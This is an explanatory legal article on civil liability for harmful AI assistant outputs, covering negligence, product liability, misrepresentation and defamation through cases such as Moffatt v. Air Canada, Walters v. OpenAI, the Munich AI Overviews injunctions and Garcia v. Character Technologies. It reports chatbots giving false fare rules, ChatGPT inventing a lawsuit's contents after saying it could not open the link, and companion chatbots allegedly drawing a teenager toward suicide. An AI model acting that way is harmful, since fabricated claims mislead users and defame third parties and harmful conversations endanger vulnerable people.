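# Legal Liability for Harmful Outputs from AI Assistants: Logs, Guardrails, Tests and Escalation as Evidence

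## What a claimant must prove, and against whom

Civil liability for the output of AI assistants determines who pays when a conversational program gives dangerous advice, invents a fact or encourages someone to do harm. An assistant here means any such program that the public uses, including general chatbots such as ChatGPT, companion chatbots that play characters, and customer-service bots on shop websites. Very little of the law is new. Claimants sue for negligence, defective products, false statement and unfair trading, and try to prove their claims largely from records that the company made. Most suits over deaths and injuries had reached no judgment on the merits by early December 2026, so judges have mostly written about what a claimant may allege rather than what a company did.

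In an invented case, a customer asks the assistant on a hardware shop's website whether she can use a bleach spray and an acidic limescale remover together. The assistant replies that they are safe to mix. She mixes them, the bleach and acid give off chlorine gas, and she spends two nights in hospital. The *developer* is the company that trained the language model behind the assistant. The *deployer* is the company that offered the assistant to the public, in this case the shop, which licensed the model, wrote its instructions and connected it to the product catalogue. The *user* is the customer. One company can be both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT. When they are separate, the developer has the model's safety tests, while the deployer has its own instructions and checks and, usually, the conversation log, which contains the prompts and replies with their times. A claimant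 who sues only one of them may find that the other holds the records she needs.

### Negligence

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, meaning the care a careful company would take in the same position. The claimant must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused her injury, and that the damage is of a kind the law compensates.

Companies behind chatbots often dispute that they owed a duty of care, especially when users harm themselves. Character Technologies, which runs a companion chatbot, made this argument after a Florida mother, Megan Garcia, sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. Florida courts normally impose a duty to prevent suicide only on those with custody of the person, such as a hospital, and Garcia conceded that the company did not have custody. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Anne Conway, a federal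 judge in Florida, accepted a duty on a broader ground. She reasoned that anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk to others, and who is in a position to control that risk, must take precautions, and she found the complaint "replete" with allegations that the defendants knew of the dangers. Company records therefore matter here as evidence of foreseeability, meaning whether a careful company would have expected this kind of harm. For example, an email in which a shop employee wonders what happens if someone asks the chatbot about bleach would be strong evidence that the harm was foreseeable.

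The duty gets harder to establish further up the supply chain. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers backed by the Ministry of Justice, published a legal statement on AI harms under English law. The statement does not bind judges, but Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* notes that courts have widely cited the group's earlier ones. According to *AI liability*, by the law firm A&O Shearman, the taskforce thinks the developer of a narrow tool may owe a duty if it knew, or should have known, that errors were likely, hard for users to spot and apt to cause harm. It thinks the developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty for uses that nobody foresaw or tested enough. This makes the shop the more likely defendant, because it chose to offer the model to customers who buy bleach.

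The company's own files matter most for proving breach. They may show whether anyone tested the assistant on questions about mixing chemicals before launch, and whether it had a guardrail (any control meant to prevent harmful output) that someone switched off because it annoyed customers. The taskforce expects English judges to look at industry guidance, expert evidence, model selection and testing. American judges often weigh the cost of a precaution against the harm it would probably have averted. Under a doctrine called negligence per se, a claimant can sometimes skip this inquiry by showing that the defendant broke a statute that protects people like her. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) includes the motion in which plaintiffs' lawyers asked a California court to group suits against OpenAI. They used negligence per se in four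 of the eight suits the motion describes.

Causation usually means that the injury would not have happened but for the breach. In California the claimant must show that the negligence was a "substantial factor" in the harm, according to the Judicial Council of California's model jury instruction *CACI No. 1220. Negligence*. The log can prove that the assistant gave the advice, but it can also defeat the claim if, for example, the customer wrote two messages earlier that she had already mixed the bottles. OpenAI is using a log in its defense against the suit over the death of Adam Raine, aged 16. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's argument that the full chat history shows ChatGPT directing him to seek help more than 100 times, and includes his own account of having had suicidal thoughts years before he used it.

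Hogan Lovells, another law firm, thinks causation may be the hardest element for plaintiffs to prove, partly because companies keep updating their models, which makes it hard to identify the version that caused the harm. The UK taskforce suggests that experts might run simulations with different inputs or guardrails to see whether the reply would have changed. The shop can run these simulations only if it kept the prompt, its instructions and the model version. If it did not, an English court may draw inferences against it or treat the claimant's evidence more generously. Some statutes go further and create a presumption of defect when a defendant withholds evidence.

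The company's files matter least for proving damage, because the hospital's records do that, but the kind of damage can still decide the case. Bristows points out that English law generally compensates economic loss in negligence only where one party voluntarily assumed responsibility to the other in a "special relationship". Ramakrishnan, in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, wants courts to extend the duty of care to economic and emotional injury when a model behaves much as a human wrongdoer would. Ramakrishnan would also let a claimant reach the jury without further evidence of breach when a model behaves that way or clearly fails legitimate safety expectations. If courts adopted the second proposal, company records would matter much less in negligence, because the claimant could rely on the reply itself as evidence of breach.

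### Strict product liability

Strict liability lets a claimant recover from the maker or seller of a defective product without proving carelessness. The defect may be a manufacturing flaw, a bad design or missing instructions or warnings, the kinds listed in the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1200. Strict Liability* (2023). Suits over AI assistants mostly allege bad design and missing warnings.

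For a product liability claim, though, the assistant first has to be a product. OpenAI's filings call ChatGPT a "software-based service", according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), and courts have typically seen software that way, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). In *Garcia*, Conway treated the app as a product so far as the claims arose from its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not so far as they arose from ideas or expressions in the conversations.

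That line is hard to apply to the shop. The claimant could say that the assistant told her bleach and acid were safe together, which sounds like a complaint about information, or that the shop released a cleaning-products assistant with no check for dangerous mixtures, which is a complaint about design. Both complaints concern the same sentence from the assistant. A design document showing that the shop deliberately left out the check would help her establish the second. In England she would probably fail either way, because the Consumer Protection Act 1987 generally covers AI only inside a physical product, although the Law Commission plans to review the position of pure software.

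In California, a claimant can use either or both of two tests to prove that a design was defective. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability* (2025) sets out the consumer-expectations test. Under this test, she must show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would have expected in an intended or reasonably foreseeable use or misuse, and that this failure was a substantial factor in her harm. The ordinary consumer is hypothetical, so the claimant's own expectations do not count.

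Under this test, the company may not use expert testimony that the design's benefits outweigh its risks, and what scientists knew about the danger is irrelevant. Even extensive safety records, such as test results, therefore do little to help the shop, while the jury can see from the log what the shopper asked and what the assistant answered. But the judge must first find enough evidence that ordinary consumers can form minimum safety expectations in the circumstances. Shoppers surely expect that a shop will not tell them to make chlorine gas, but it is much less settled what users expect of a companion chatbot several hours into a conversation about suicide.

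The defendant's design records become relevant again under the risk-benefit test, which lawyers elsewhere call risk-utility. Once the claimant shows that the design caused her injury, the defendant has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks, taking account of how grave and likely the danger was and what a safer design would have cost. Plaintiff Magazine's *Products-liability jury instructions* still calls this the harder route for claimants, but a company that kept no record of the alternatives it considered will struggle to meet its burden. In many other states the claimant must show a reasonable alternative design, which is one reason *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes "strict" liability for design and warnings as having moved towards negligence. She would look for that alternative in the defendant's own files, such as a filter that engineers built, tested and shelved.

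The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1205. Strict Liability* (2025) lists seven elements of failure to warn. Most of the argument is about whether the risk was known, or knowable from generally accepted scientific knowledge, when the company distributed the product; whether ordinary consumers would have recognised it; and whether the lack of a warning was a substantial factor in the harm. California courts hold a manufacturer to the knowledge of an expert in its field, so the shop cannot avoid liability because it never investigated the risk, though it may try to show that nobody could have known of it at the time. Whether the shop had sensible reasons for omitting the warning is irrelevant under strict liability but central to a claim for *negligent* failure to warn.

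The useful records are dated copies of the screens customers saw and any complaints that arrived before the accident. A defendant wins if the injury would have happened despite a proper warning, and under the Florida law in *Garcia* a claimant who did not read a product's warning loses on causation. This is a difficulty for the customer because bleach bottles carry such a warning, but she can answer that the shop's assistant contradicted it.

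### False statements

A customer who only wasted money on the wrong cleaner would do better with a claim of negligent misrepresentation. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a dispute over an airline chatbot's account of a fare rule, the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal required the claimant to show a duty of care, an untrue representation, negligence, reasonable reliance and resulting loss. The log proves that the assistant made the untrue statement. Together with evidence of a purchase one minute later, it also helps prove reliance.

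Negligence is less obvious, because nobody at the shop chose the words. The law firm Slaughter and May, summarising the UK taskforce, places the carelessness in the human decisions about design, testing and deployment that allowed the output. The statement must also be the defendant's own. In the taskforce's view, a court would probably attribute to a business what its website chatbot tells customers, but the model's developer is unlikely to count as having made any statement to them. A clear notice that replies are AI-generated and unreviewed weakens the claim, so the shop will want proof that the notice was on the screen that day. Deceit, the fraudulent version, requires a person who knew the statement was false or was reckless about it, which is very hard to show without internal messages.

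Now suppose the assistant had also said, falsely, that a rival brand's manufacturer had poisoned forty people. The manufacturer's claim would be for defamation, which is a false statement of fact about an identifiable person or company, communicated to someone else, that damages its reputation. American law also requires fault, which generally means at least carelessness if the claimant is a private person, and knowledge of the falsehood or reckless disregard for the truth if the claimant is a public figure. In English law, according to the taskforce, liability depends on whether the defendant "published" the output, for example because a person reviewed it or a business deployed the AI to make public statements. The key record is an earlier complaint, because a company that received a letter about this falsehood in March, and whose assistant was still repeating it in June, will find it hard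 to argue that it did not know.

### Consumer-protection law

Consumer-protection claims focus on how the company presented its product rather than on a single reply. Under Florida's statute, a claimant must prove a deceptive act or unfair practice, causation and actual damages. Conway allowed Garcia's claim under that statute to proceed based on allegations that the chatbot's characters insisted they were real people. If the alleged deception amounts to fraud, the claimant must also specify who said what, when and where, how the statement misled her, and what the defendant gained.

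California plaintiffs have taken the idea further. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes a claim by the parents of Zane Shamblin, who died by suicide at 23, that OpenAI in effect practised psychotherapy without a licence. If the shop's banner promised "advice checked by our experts", a staff list with no chemist on it would disprove the promise, and a bad test report in the marketing manager's inbox would make the shop's position worse. Claims of this kind are a good reason for companies to follow the advice in Corporate Compliance Insights' *Negligence & AI* and be cautious in how they talk about their commitment to AI best practices.

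### Developer, deployer or both

Contracts divide much of the risk between companies before anyone is harmed. A&O Shearman describes application developers and deployers as a "squeezed middle" that may be unable to recover from the model's developer what its own customers can claim from it. The injured customer has no contract with the model's developer and will often sue every company involved. *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over 'paranoid delusions'* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) reports that the heirs of an 83-year-old Connecticut woman sued both companies over a murder-suicide.

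Under American product law, a component maker is liable if its part was defective and caused the harm, or if it substantially took part in integrating the part into a product that became defective as a result. Conway let Garcia proceed against Google on this basis, because she alleged that Google had contributed technology to the chatbot's model and supplied the specialised computing behind it. It therefore matters how closely a developer and a deployer worked together, and the evidence is routine material such as support emails, integration notes, and safety guidance that one side sent and the other ignored. In California, a manufacturer with no effective way to reach the final consumer may rely on the seller to pass on a warning. If a developer told the shop in writing not to offer chemical-safety advice without a filter, that document is strong evidence for the developer and against the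 shop.

The user's fault tends to reduce the damages rather than defeat the claim. Under California product liability law, misuse is a complete defence only when it was unforeseeable and the sole cause of the injury. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes using the interaction log as the main evidence for dividing fault between user and developer. It argues that foreseeability may establish a duty but does not give a court a way to divide the blame for a long exchange.

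When one wrongdoer cannot pay, the claimant may collect the whole sum from any of the others under joint and several liability, but only each one's own share under several liability. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) favours joint and several liability for negligent deployers and users of generative AI. It concludes from a study of mock jurors that real jurors are unlikely to find an innocent deployer at fault just to get the victim paid, though the mock jurors had no real victim in front of them.

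### Two defences that can end a case early

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US federal statute, bars civil claims that would hold an online service liable for publishing content that someone else supplied. A company that invokes it to defend an AI assistant must explain why words its own model generated are someone else's content.

A defendant raising the First Amendment defence argues that a court may not impose liability for an assistant's output because the output is speech, which the US Constitution protects for listeners as well as speakers. Conway allowed Character Technologies to assert its users' right to receive speech but was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that the output was speech.

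### From complaint to verdict

A civil suit starts with a complaint, in which the claimant alleges what happened and which legal rules the defendant broke. These allegations are not evidence. The defendant usually answers with a motion to dismiss, which California courts call a demurrer, and argues that the law gives no remedy even if every alleged fact is true. OpenAI did this in the suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, telling the court that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

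At this stage, the judge assumes that the facts the claimant alleges are true. In a tentative California ruling, Judge McLaughlin (2023), in *Argast vs Uber Technologies Inc*, accepted the bare allegation that Uber's app is a "product" and left proof for later. So a court that lets a claim against an AI company "proceed" has not found that the company did anything wrong. Rinkerman (2026), in *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*, gives the same caution about *Garcia*.

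Some of these rulings concern only procedure. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reported that a federal judge rejected OpenAI's argument that the case was too similar to another in state court. The February 2026 order in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) (JCCP 5431) brought together twelve suits against OpenAI in San Francisco and decided how the courts would manage them, but did not address fault.

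If the claim survives, discovery follows, in which each side must hand over relevant documents and its witnesses answer questions under oath. The customer now sees the shop's test reports for the first time; until then she has probably had little more than her own copy of the chat. Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026), in *USA Trends and Developments*, point out that a company may have to disclose its design decisions, internal testing and risk assessments even if it eventually wins on the law. After discovery, either side may ask for summary judgment, a ruling without trial when the evidence leaves no real dispute about the facts that matter. A jury, or a judge sitting alone, chooses between competing accounts only at trial. Many suits settle before then, without any findings of fact.

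### Knowledge and diligence in the same document

Suppose the shop tested its assistant before launch, and three of 200 questions about mixing products drew a dangerous answer. The test report is evidence of care, because the shop checked for the problem, but it is also evidence that the shop knew from that date that the assistant could give dangerous answers.

Google faced this problem in *Garcia*. The complaint alleges that in 2021 Google refused on safety grounds to release LaMDA, an earlier chatbot model built by the engineers who later founded Character Technologies, and that its staff had researched the dangers to users. Those facts suggest care, but they may also help Garcia show that Google aided and abetted the wrong, a claim that requires actual knowledge of it. Conway held that the alleged internal reports, if true, could support an inference that Google had that knowledge. *Addiction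 Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, adds that the court could not yet consider any corrective measures Google took after 2021. A claimant can therefore use the damaging parts of a company's record in the complaint before the court can consider the parts that help the company.

Not testing protects a company, at best, against claims that require actual knowledge, such as deceit or aiding and abetting. Most other claims depend on what the company should have known, or what was knowable, and a lack of test records does not settle that. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that the availability of safety logs and risk assessments is enough to create a duty to act on them. It draws an analogy with tugboat operators, who had to monitor weather warnings once radio receivers were available, regardless of trade custom. The UK taskforce thinks that a developer which issues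 updates to fix known risks may assume a duty of care by doing so. A&O Shearman finds that surprising, since it seems to penalise careful developers, but thinks the danger of leaving a known fault unfixed will usually be the greater concern.

If the shop's records show that someone added a filter the following week, ran the 200 questions again and got no dangerous answers, the earlier result does little damage to the shop's defence. If they show that the assistant was launched with no fix, the test report is the customer's best document.

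## Court rulings on assistants that invented facts

So far, most decisions that weigh evidence of care, and not just allegations, concern false statements. An airline lost in 2024 after filing almost no evidence about its chatbot. OpenAI won in 2025, relying on an expert report and a row-by-row log of the conversation. In May 2026 a German court ordered Google to stop making false statements about two publishers, under a rule that does not require carelessness. The three decisions apply different law, and none comes from an appeal court.

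### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the site's chatbot about bereavement fares, a discount for people who travel because a close relative has died. The chatbot answered that a customer who had already travelled could claim the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the airline did not accept claims after travel. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page that gave the rule correctly.

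Moffatt booked flights both ways, applied for the discount on 17 November and was still emailing the airline in February. After seeing a screenshot of the chat, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Air Canada still did not pay a refund, and Moffatt claimed C$880 at British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims.

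Rivers (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, treated the claim as one for negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers paraphrased this as an argument that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions" and called it "a remarkable submission". Rivers held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

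The tribunal found that Air Canada "did not take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate", because the airline's only answer was that Moffatt could have found the right rule on another page. Air Canada did not explain why customers should trust that page more than the chatbot, or why they should check one part of its site against another. The decision does not discuss testing or review, since Air Canada did not even tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was. The chat took place a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the program may well have followed a script. *Moffatt* therefore gives little idea of how much care would have been enough. Moffatt had to prove negligence on the balance of probabilities, but a screenshot of the wrong answer met that standard when Air Canada offered no evidence of its own.

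Missing documents hurt the airline in other ways too. It relied on terms in its tariff but did not file them, so the contractual defence failed. It denied the amount claimed but did not show what the bereavement fare would have been. Rivers drew an adverse inference, meaning he assumed that the missing evidence would not have helped the airline, and accepted Moffatt's figure of C$380 a flight, which came from a phone call. The award was C$812.02: C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees. (The two ticket prices in the decision add up to C$1,640.36, not the C$1,630.36 that Rivers used, so the damages seem to be C$10 short.)

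Business Law Today points out that the Moffatt ruling is not a court decision. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented the airline, and Rivers decided the case from written submissions.

### Walters v. OpenAI

On 3 May 2023 Frederick Riehl, who edits a gun-rights news site, asked ChatGPT to summarise a complaint that the Second Amendment Foundation had just filed against Washington State's attorney general. He pasted in passages from it and got an accurate summary. Then he opened a new chat and gave ChatGPT a link to the complaint. It replied that it could not access the internet or read documents. When he entered the link again, ChatGPT claimed to have reviewed the document and described a suit over embezzlement by the foundation's treasurer. On the next attempt it named the defendant as Mark Walters, a radio host known for supporting gun rights. Nobody had accused Walters of anything.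 Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board and had been Walters's friend for more than ten years, established within about 90 minutes that the story was false and never published it.

Walters sued for defamation in Georgia. The Superior Court of Gwinnett County's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint* (2024) let the case go forward without giving reasons. *Walters* is unusual because the two sides then went through discovery, and the company had to defend itself with records.

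OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) describes the company's evidence. It is one party's argument, but Walters left much of it unanswered. OpenAI filed the conversation logs, and account records showing that Riehl had accepted its terms of use in January 2023 and again on the day of the chat, when he bought a subscription. The terms warned that output might not "accurately reflect real people, places, or facts". Screenshots showed a similar notice directly below the box where he typed. Riehl had written that ChatGPT had given him "flat-out fictional" answers before. The day after the chat, he and Walters both re-entered the prompts word for word and could not reproduce the error.

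OpenAI relied on an expert, Jules White, for evidence that it had built the system with care. White reported that the company had made extensive efforts to reduce hallucinations (false output presented as fact), partly by refining its models with human feedback. He added that every major model could still hallucinate and that no developer could check the accuracy of each reply as the model generated it.

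Some of this evidence counts against OpenAI. When Riehl challenged the story, ChatGPT replied that the document "appears to be a genuine legal complaint" against Walters, which did not warn him that the story might be false. According to a footnote in the memorandum, Riehl also testified that he suspected at one point that ChatGPT had found some other lawsuit against Walters in non-public files. He therefore did not dismiss the story as quickly as the main text suggests.

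Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment in May 2025 on three independent grounds, which Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) summarises. One was that the output had no defamatory meaning. The test in Georgia is whether readers could reasonably understand a statement as describing actual facts about the claimant. Cason held that a reader in Riehl's position could not, because ChatGPT's replies had included warnings that it could not open the link and had no information after a certain date, OpenAI had repeatedly warned him about errors, and he did not believe the story.

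Walters also failed to prove fault. According to the order, quoted in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* on Eric Goldman's blog, he offered no evidence of "what procedures a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have employed" or that OpenAI fell short of them. He did not rebut White's evidence that OpenAI led the industry in reducing errors. Having failed to prove negligence, he could not meet the higher standard of knowledge or recklessness that applied to him as a public figure.

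Finally, Walters could recover no damages. He admitted in testimony that the output had not harmed him, and Georgia law allows punitive damages only if the claimant first asks for a correction, which he never did.

A month before the judgment, the Superior Court of Gwinnett County's *Order Unsealing Records* (2025) made OpenAI's evidence public. A New York University law clinic had asked the court to open the sealed parts of the file, and neither side opposed the request. A company that uses internal material to show it took care should expect future claimants' lawyers to read it.

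### The German injunctions

Google's AI Overviews are summaries written by a language model and shown with the ordinary search results. In January 2026, a search for a Munich publisher's online shop together with the German word for "scam", a term suggested by Google's own autocomplete, produced an overview that began with "Yes". The overview described the publisher as known for dubious practices, such as luring customers into subscription traps and often changing its name, and included advice not to pay unjustified demands. The model had apparently confused the publisher with other businesses. The first source listed was a law firm's warning that did not mention the publisher.

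On 28 May 2026 a regional court in Munich granted most of the interim injunction that the publisher and a subsidiary had applied for (LG München I, 2026). Google had argued that it merely displayed other people's information and was liable only if someone alerted it to an obvious violation. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had set that rule for search results in 2018, reasoning that a search engine cannot vet the whole web and has no contact with the people who write it. The Munich court refused to extend that rule to AI Overviews. The overview summarised the results in its own words and order, and connected the publisher with companies that none of the linked pages connected it with. The court reasoned that Google had introduced the AI and only Google could influence its algorithms, so the statements counted as Google's own.

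The publishers relied on a German provision that lets a court order someone to stop without finding fault, so Google's efforts to prevent errors made no difference.

Google also argued that readers could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that the chance to disprove a statement does not normally excuse it. It compared the overview to a magazine's front page, which many people read without opening the magazine. The overview made sense on its own and contained no hint that it might be unreliable. The judges added that the feature would be much less useful than Google said it was if everyone had to check every link.

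In interim proceedings, a claimant has to make the facts credible, which is less than full proof. The publishers supported their case with a sworn statement that they had no connection with the other companies, and Google offered nothing substantial against it. Google pointed to bad customer reviews, but the court found that these did not show that the complaints in them were true and were not solid evidence of subscription traps. Each breach of the order can cost Google up to €250,000. The publishers did not ask for damages, and the court refused to ban two of the phrases they challenged. ASIS International (2026), an association of security professionals, reported that the decision was not final and that Google planned to appeal.

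The Hamburg regional court had reached a similar result in September 2025. It issued an interim injunction against xAI after its chatbot Grok falsely posted that the campaign group Campact received taxpayers' money. The court treated the post as xAI's own statement.

### Pending suits against Google

*Wolf River Electric v. Google* would be a better test of American law than *Walters*, because the claimant says that people believed the falsehood and acted on it. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* describes the complaint that Wolf River, a solar contractor, filed in a Minnesota state court in March 2025. Customers cancelled contracts in late 2024, and some told the company they had read on Google that it had settled a lawsuit with the state attorney general over deceptive sales practices. There had been no such lawsuit. According to The Star's *Who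 pays when AI is wrong* (2025), Wolf River's managers tried to correct the text with Google's tools before suing, but failed.

No court has yet ruled on whether any of this makes Google liable. Google moved the case to federal court, but Judge Jeffrey Bryan sent it back in January 2026 because Google had acted too late. Google already knew that the case qualified for federal court from a letter in which Wolf River put its damages at more than $24 million (Mealey's, *Google's Removal Of AI Defamation Case Untimely, Judge Says*, 2026). According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), Wolf River's economic losses make its case considerably stronger.

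Two people have also sued Google. The activist Robby Starbuck sued in Delaware in October 2025, alleging that Google's models falsely linked him to sexual assault. According to OECD's *Canadian Musician Sues Google Over AI-Generated Defamation* (2026), the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac sued after an AI Overview wrongly identified him as a sex offender. He says a concert of his was cancelled as a result. Search Engine Journal reports that the false summary no longer appears, and that Google warns on its help pages that AI responses may include mistakes. If MacIsaac's account is right, that warning did not prevent the cancellation.

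### When a warning protects the company

In defamation law, a warning protects the company by affecting how the reader understands the statement. The person the statement is about usually hasn't seen the warning or agreed to it. The useful evidence is therefore what the reader saw, when they saw it, and what they already knew.

The facts of *Walters* were close to the best a defendant could hope for. The law firm Benesch reads the ruling mainly as a win for the disclaimer, which in its view effectively refuted the idea that a reasonable reader would take the output as fact. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* is more careful. It lists four facts that the court emphasised, and only one is the terms of use. The others are that ChatGPT had told Riehl it could not open the document, that he had the real complaint, and that he quickly recognised the story as invented. A homeowner choosing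 a solar contractor has none of Riehl's advantages.

As far as the decision records, Moffatt got no general warning about the chatbot, but its wrong answer included a link to the correct rule. That link was more helpful than any terms of use, yet Air Canada still lost. This may be partly because Air Canada decides its own refund rules, so customers have every reason to believe its answers about them, whereas OpenAI has no special knowledge of lawsuits in Washington State. If so, a disclaimer will give less protection to a deployer whose assistant answers questions about the deployer's own prices and policies than to the developer of a general chatbot.

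The placement of a warning also matters. Google labelled its summary as an AI overview and put more information behind a three-dot menu. The Munich court still found nothing in the overview to suggest that the text might be wrong, and the direct "Yes" at the start suggested the opposite. A warning that appears only on a help page is even weaker than Google's label and menu.

Warnings may also lose force over time. Tedone (2026), in *AI one year on*, expects users to treat output as authoritative despite disclaimers as AI becomes more accurate and more trusted. However, she thinks a claimant might also struggle in England on the facts of *Walters*, because section 1 of the Defamation Act 2013 requires serious harm to reputation and the only reader did not believe the statement. She is more interested in whether an English court would reject the claim for the same reasons.

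### Does Walters reward boilerplate?

Before the ruling, AEI, an American think tank, objected that OpenAI was asking users to treat its output as fiction for the purposes of defamation law. Walters's lawyers similarly argued, in a brief quoted in Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*, that OpenAI offers ChatGPT as a research tool, that research tools are not works of fiction, and that a jury should decide whether users would believe it. Eric Goldman's blog is unsympathetic to Walters's suit but accepts that if disclaimers alone can defeat a claim, such litigation is "moot". It also raises a concern about the negligence finding, because a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard that the court measured it against.

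The argument for the ruling is that no developer can build a language model that never makes things up. Walters's lawyer had argued that a prudent person would not have released a system that does, according to the ABA Journal. Cason rejected this because it would make developers strictly liable for every mistaken output. AEI pointed out that OpenAI had won because of its efforts to reduce errors as well as its warnings, which gives other companies a reason to make similar efforts.

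This is a good answer to the claim that releasing ChatGPT was negligent in itself, but a claimant could make a much narrower argument. ChatGPT responded to Riehl that it could not open a link, then gave a description of the link's contents when he pasted it again. An expert for Walters could have asked for records showing whether OpenAI tested for that failure before release, how often it occurred and whether anyone had proposed a fix, and compared them with what other developers did. Walters called no such expert, so Cason's finding that OpenAI took care rests on one side's evidence. In the next case, the claimant may have hired an expert to review the test results.

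The German approach avoids some of the difficulty. The Munich court was not awarding damages, so it required Google only to stop making particular statements about two companies, not to have built a perfect system. Google argued that liability for such statements would make AI in search engines impossible, but did not substantiate this.

### Notice and correction

A disclaimer covers errors in general, but it does not help much once someone reports a particular false statement, because the company then has to account for what it did about that statement. Such reports could have a large effect on American law. AEI quotes Cason as finding no evidence that OpenAI's staff "had any way of knowing" Riehl would probably get a false answer. An earlier complaint could supply that evidence if the assistant went on repeating the claim, though it would not be conclusive, because people also complain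 about true statements.

The Munich judgment contains the most detailed record so far of a company handling such a complaint. The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February 2026, by post and by email. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and referred the lawyers to an online form, which they filled in. By their account, a search on 10 February still produced much the same text. On 24 February Google asked for more information.

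Google argued that the complaint did not reveal an obvious violation, since it could not know whether the publishers were connected with the other companies. LG München I thought that Google could have found out enough by itself. Google "is certainly capable of verifying the content" against the pages the overview was based on, in the translation given by PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, and it had not done so even after the publishers complained. The court left open whether a duty to check might begin only with a complaint, because the publishers had undoubtedly made one. If a higher court adopts that limit, many German cases will depend on when the complaint arrived.

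By then, a newer version of the overview expressly distinguished the publisher from the dubious company. Google argued that this made an injunction unnecessary, but the court issued one anyway. Evidence that someone had read the complaint, compared the overview with its sources and fixed the mistake might have helped Google. But Google attributed the change to machine learning, which suggests that the text might change back in the same way.

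Proving that a correction worked is harder for an AI company than it was for newspapers, because an assistant writes a new answer each time. Riehl and Walters repeated the original prompts the next day and the accusation did not come back, even though OpenAI had not yet heard of the problem. If a company runs the reported prompt once after a complaint and the false claim does not appear, that is weak evidence of a fix. The company would need to run the prompt many times, with varied wording, before and after the change.

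## Lawsuits over suicide, violence and dangerous medical advice

None of the main suits over deaths and injuries has reached summary judgment, as *Walters* did. In the most detailed ruling, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the judge decided which claims could go ahead, and the parties settled before a jury heard any evidence. Most other rulings have been about which court should hear a case and when. Almost every account of what the assistants said, or what the companies knew, therefore comes from one side's lawyers.

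### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025) summarizes Megan Garcia's complaint over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III. According to the complaint, Sewell was 14 when he downloaded the Character.AI app in April 2023, when it was rated for ages 12 and over. He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were sexual. He became withdrawn and left his school basketball team. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it, exchanged affectionate messages with a character about coming "home" to her, and died by suicide moments afterwards.

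The defendants argued that the app was a service, so strict product liability could not apply. Judge Anne Conway had little guidance from Florida law, which follows a standard statement of the law that does not define "product" and gives only tangible examples, such as a car, a water heater and a chair. Courts generally refuse to treat words and ideas as products, and one had refused in a suit over a video game that had allegedly inspired a stabbing. But a Florida trial court had accepted that Lyft's app was a product when a person hit by a Lyft driver claimed that the app had distracted the driver. That claim concerned how the app worked rather than any idea it expressed.

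Garcia's complaint included allegations about both content and design. The content allegations concerned the sexual conversations and the characters' remarks about suicide. Those about design concerned the missing age checks, the lack of any way to report a character or block indecent material, and the human mannerisms, such as stuttering, that the company had programmed in. Conway allowed product claims over the design, reasoning that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects".

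A later court could use that reasoning to treat almost any complaint about content as a complaint about design, because every sentence an assistant writes depends on its design. The reasoning also has little Florida authority behind it. Besides the Lyft ruling, Conway cited a recommendation in a case against the dating app Grindr, but the parties ended that case before the court had adopted the recommendation.

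In their First Amendment defense, the defendants compared the chats to conversations with video-game characters and with people on social media, both of which the Constitution protects. Conway asked how the chats resembled those conversations and said the defendants had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech." She drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a platform's owners make a protected choice when they let an AI tool decide which posts are hateful. Barrett was writing about removing other people's posts, and she raised the question without answering it.

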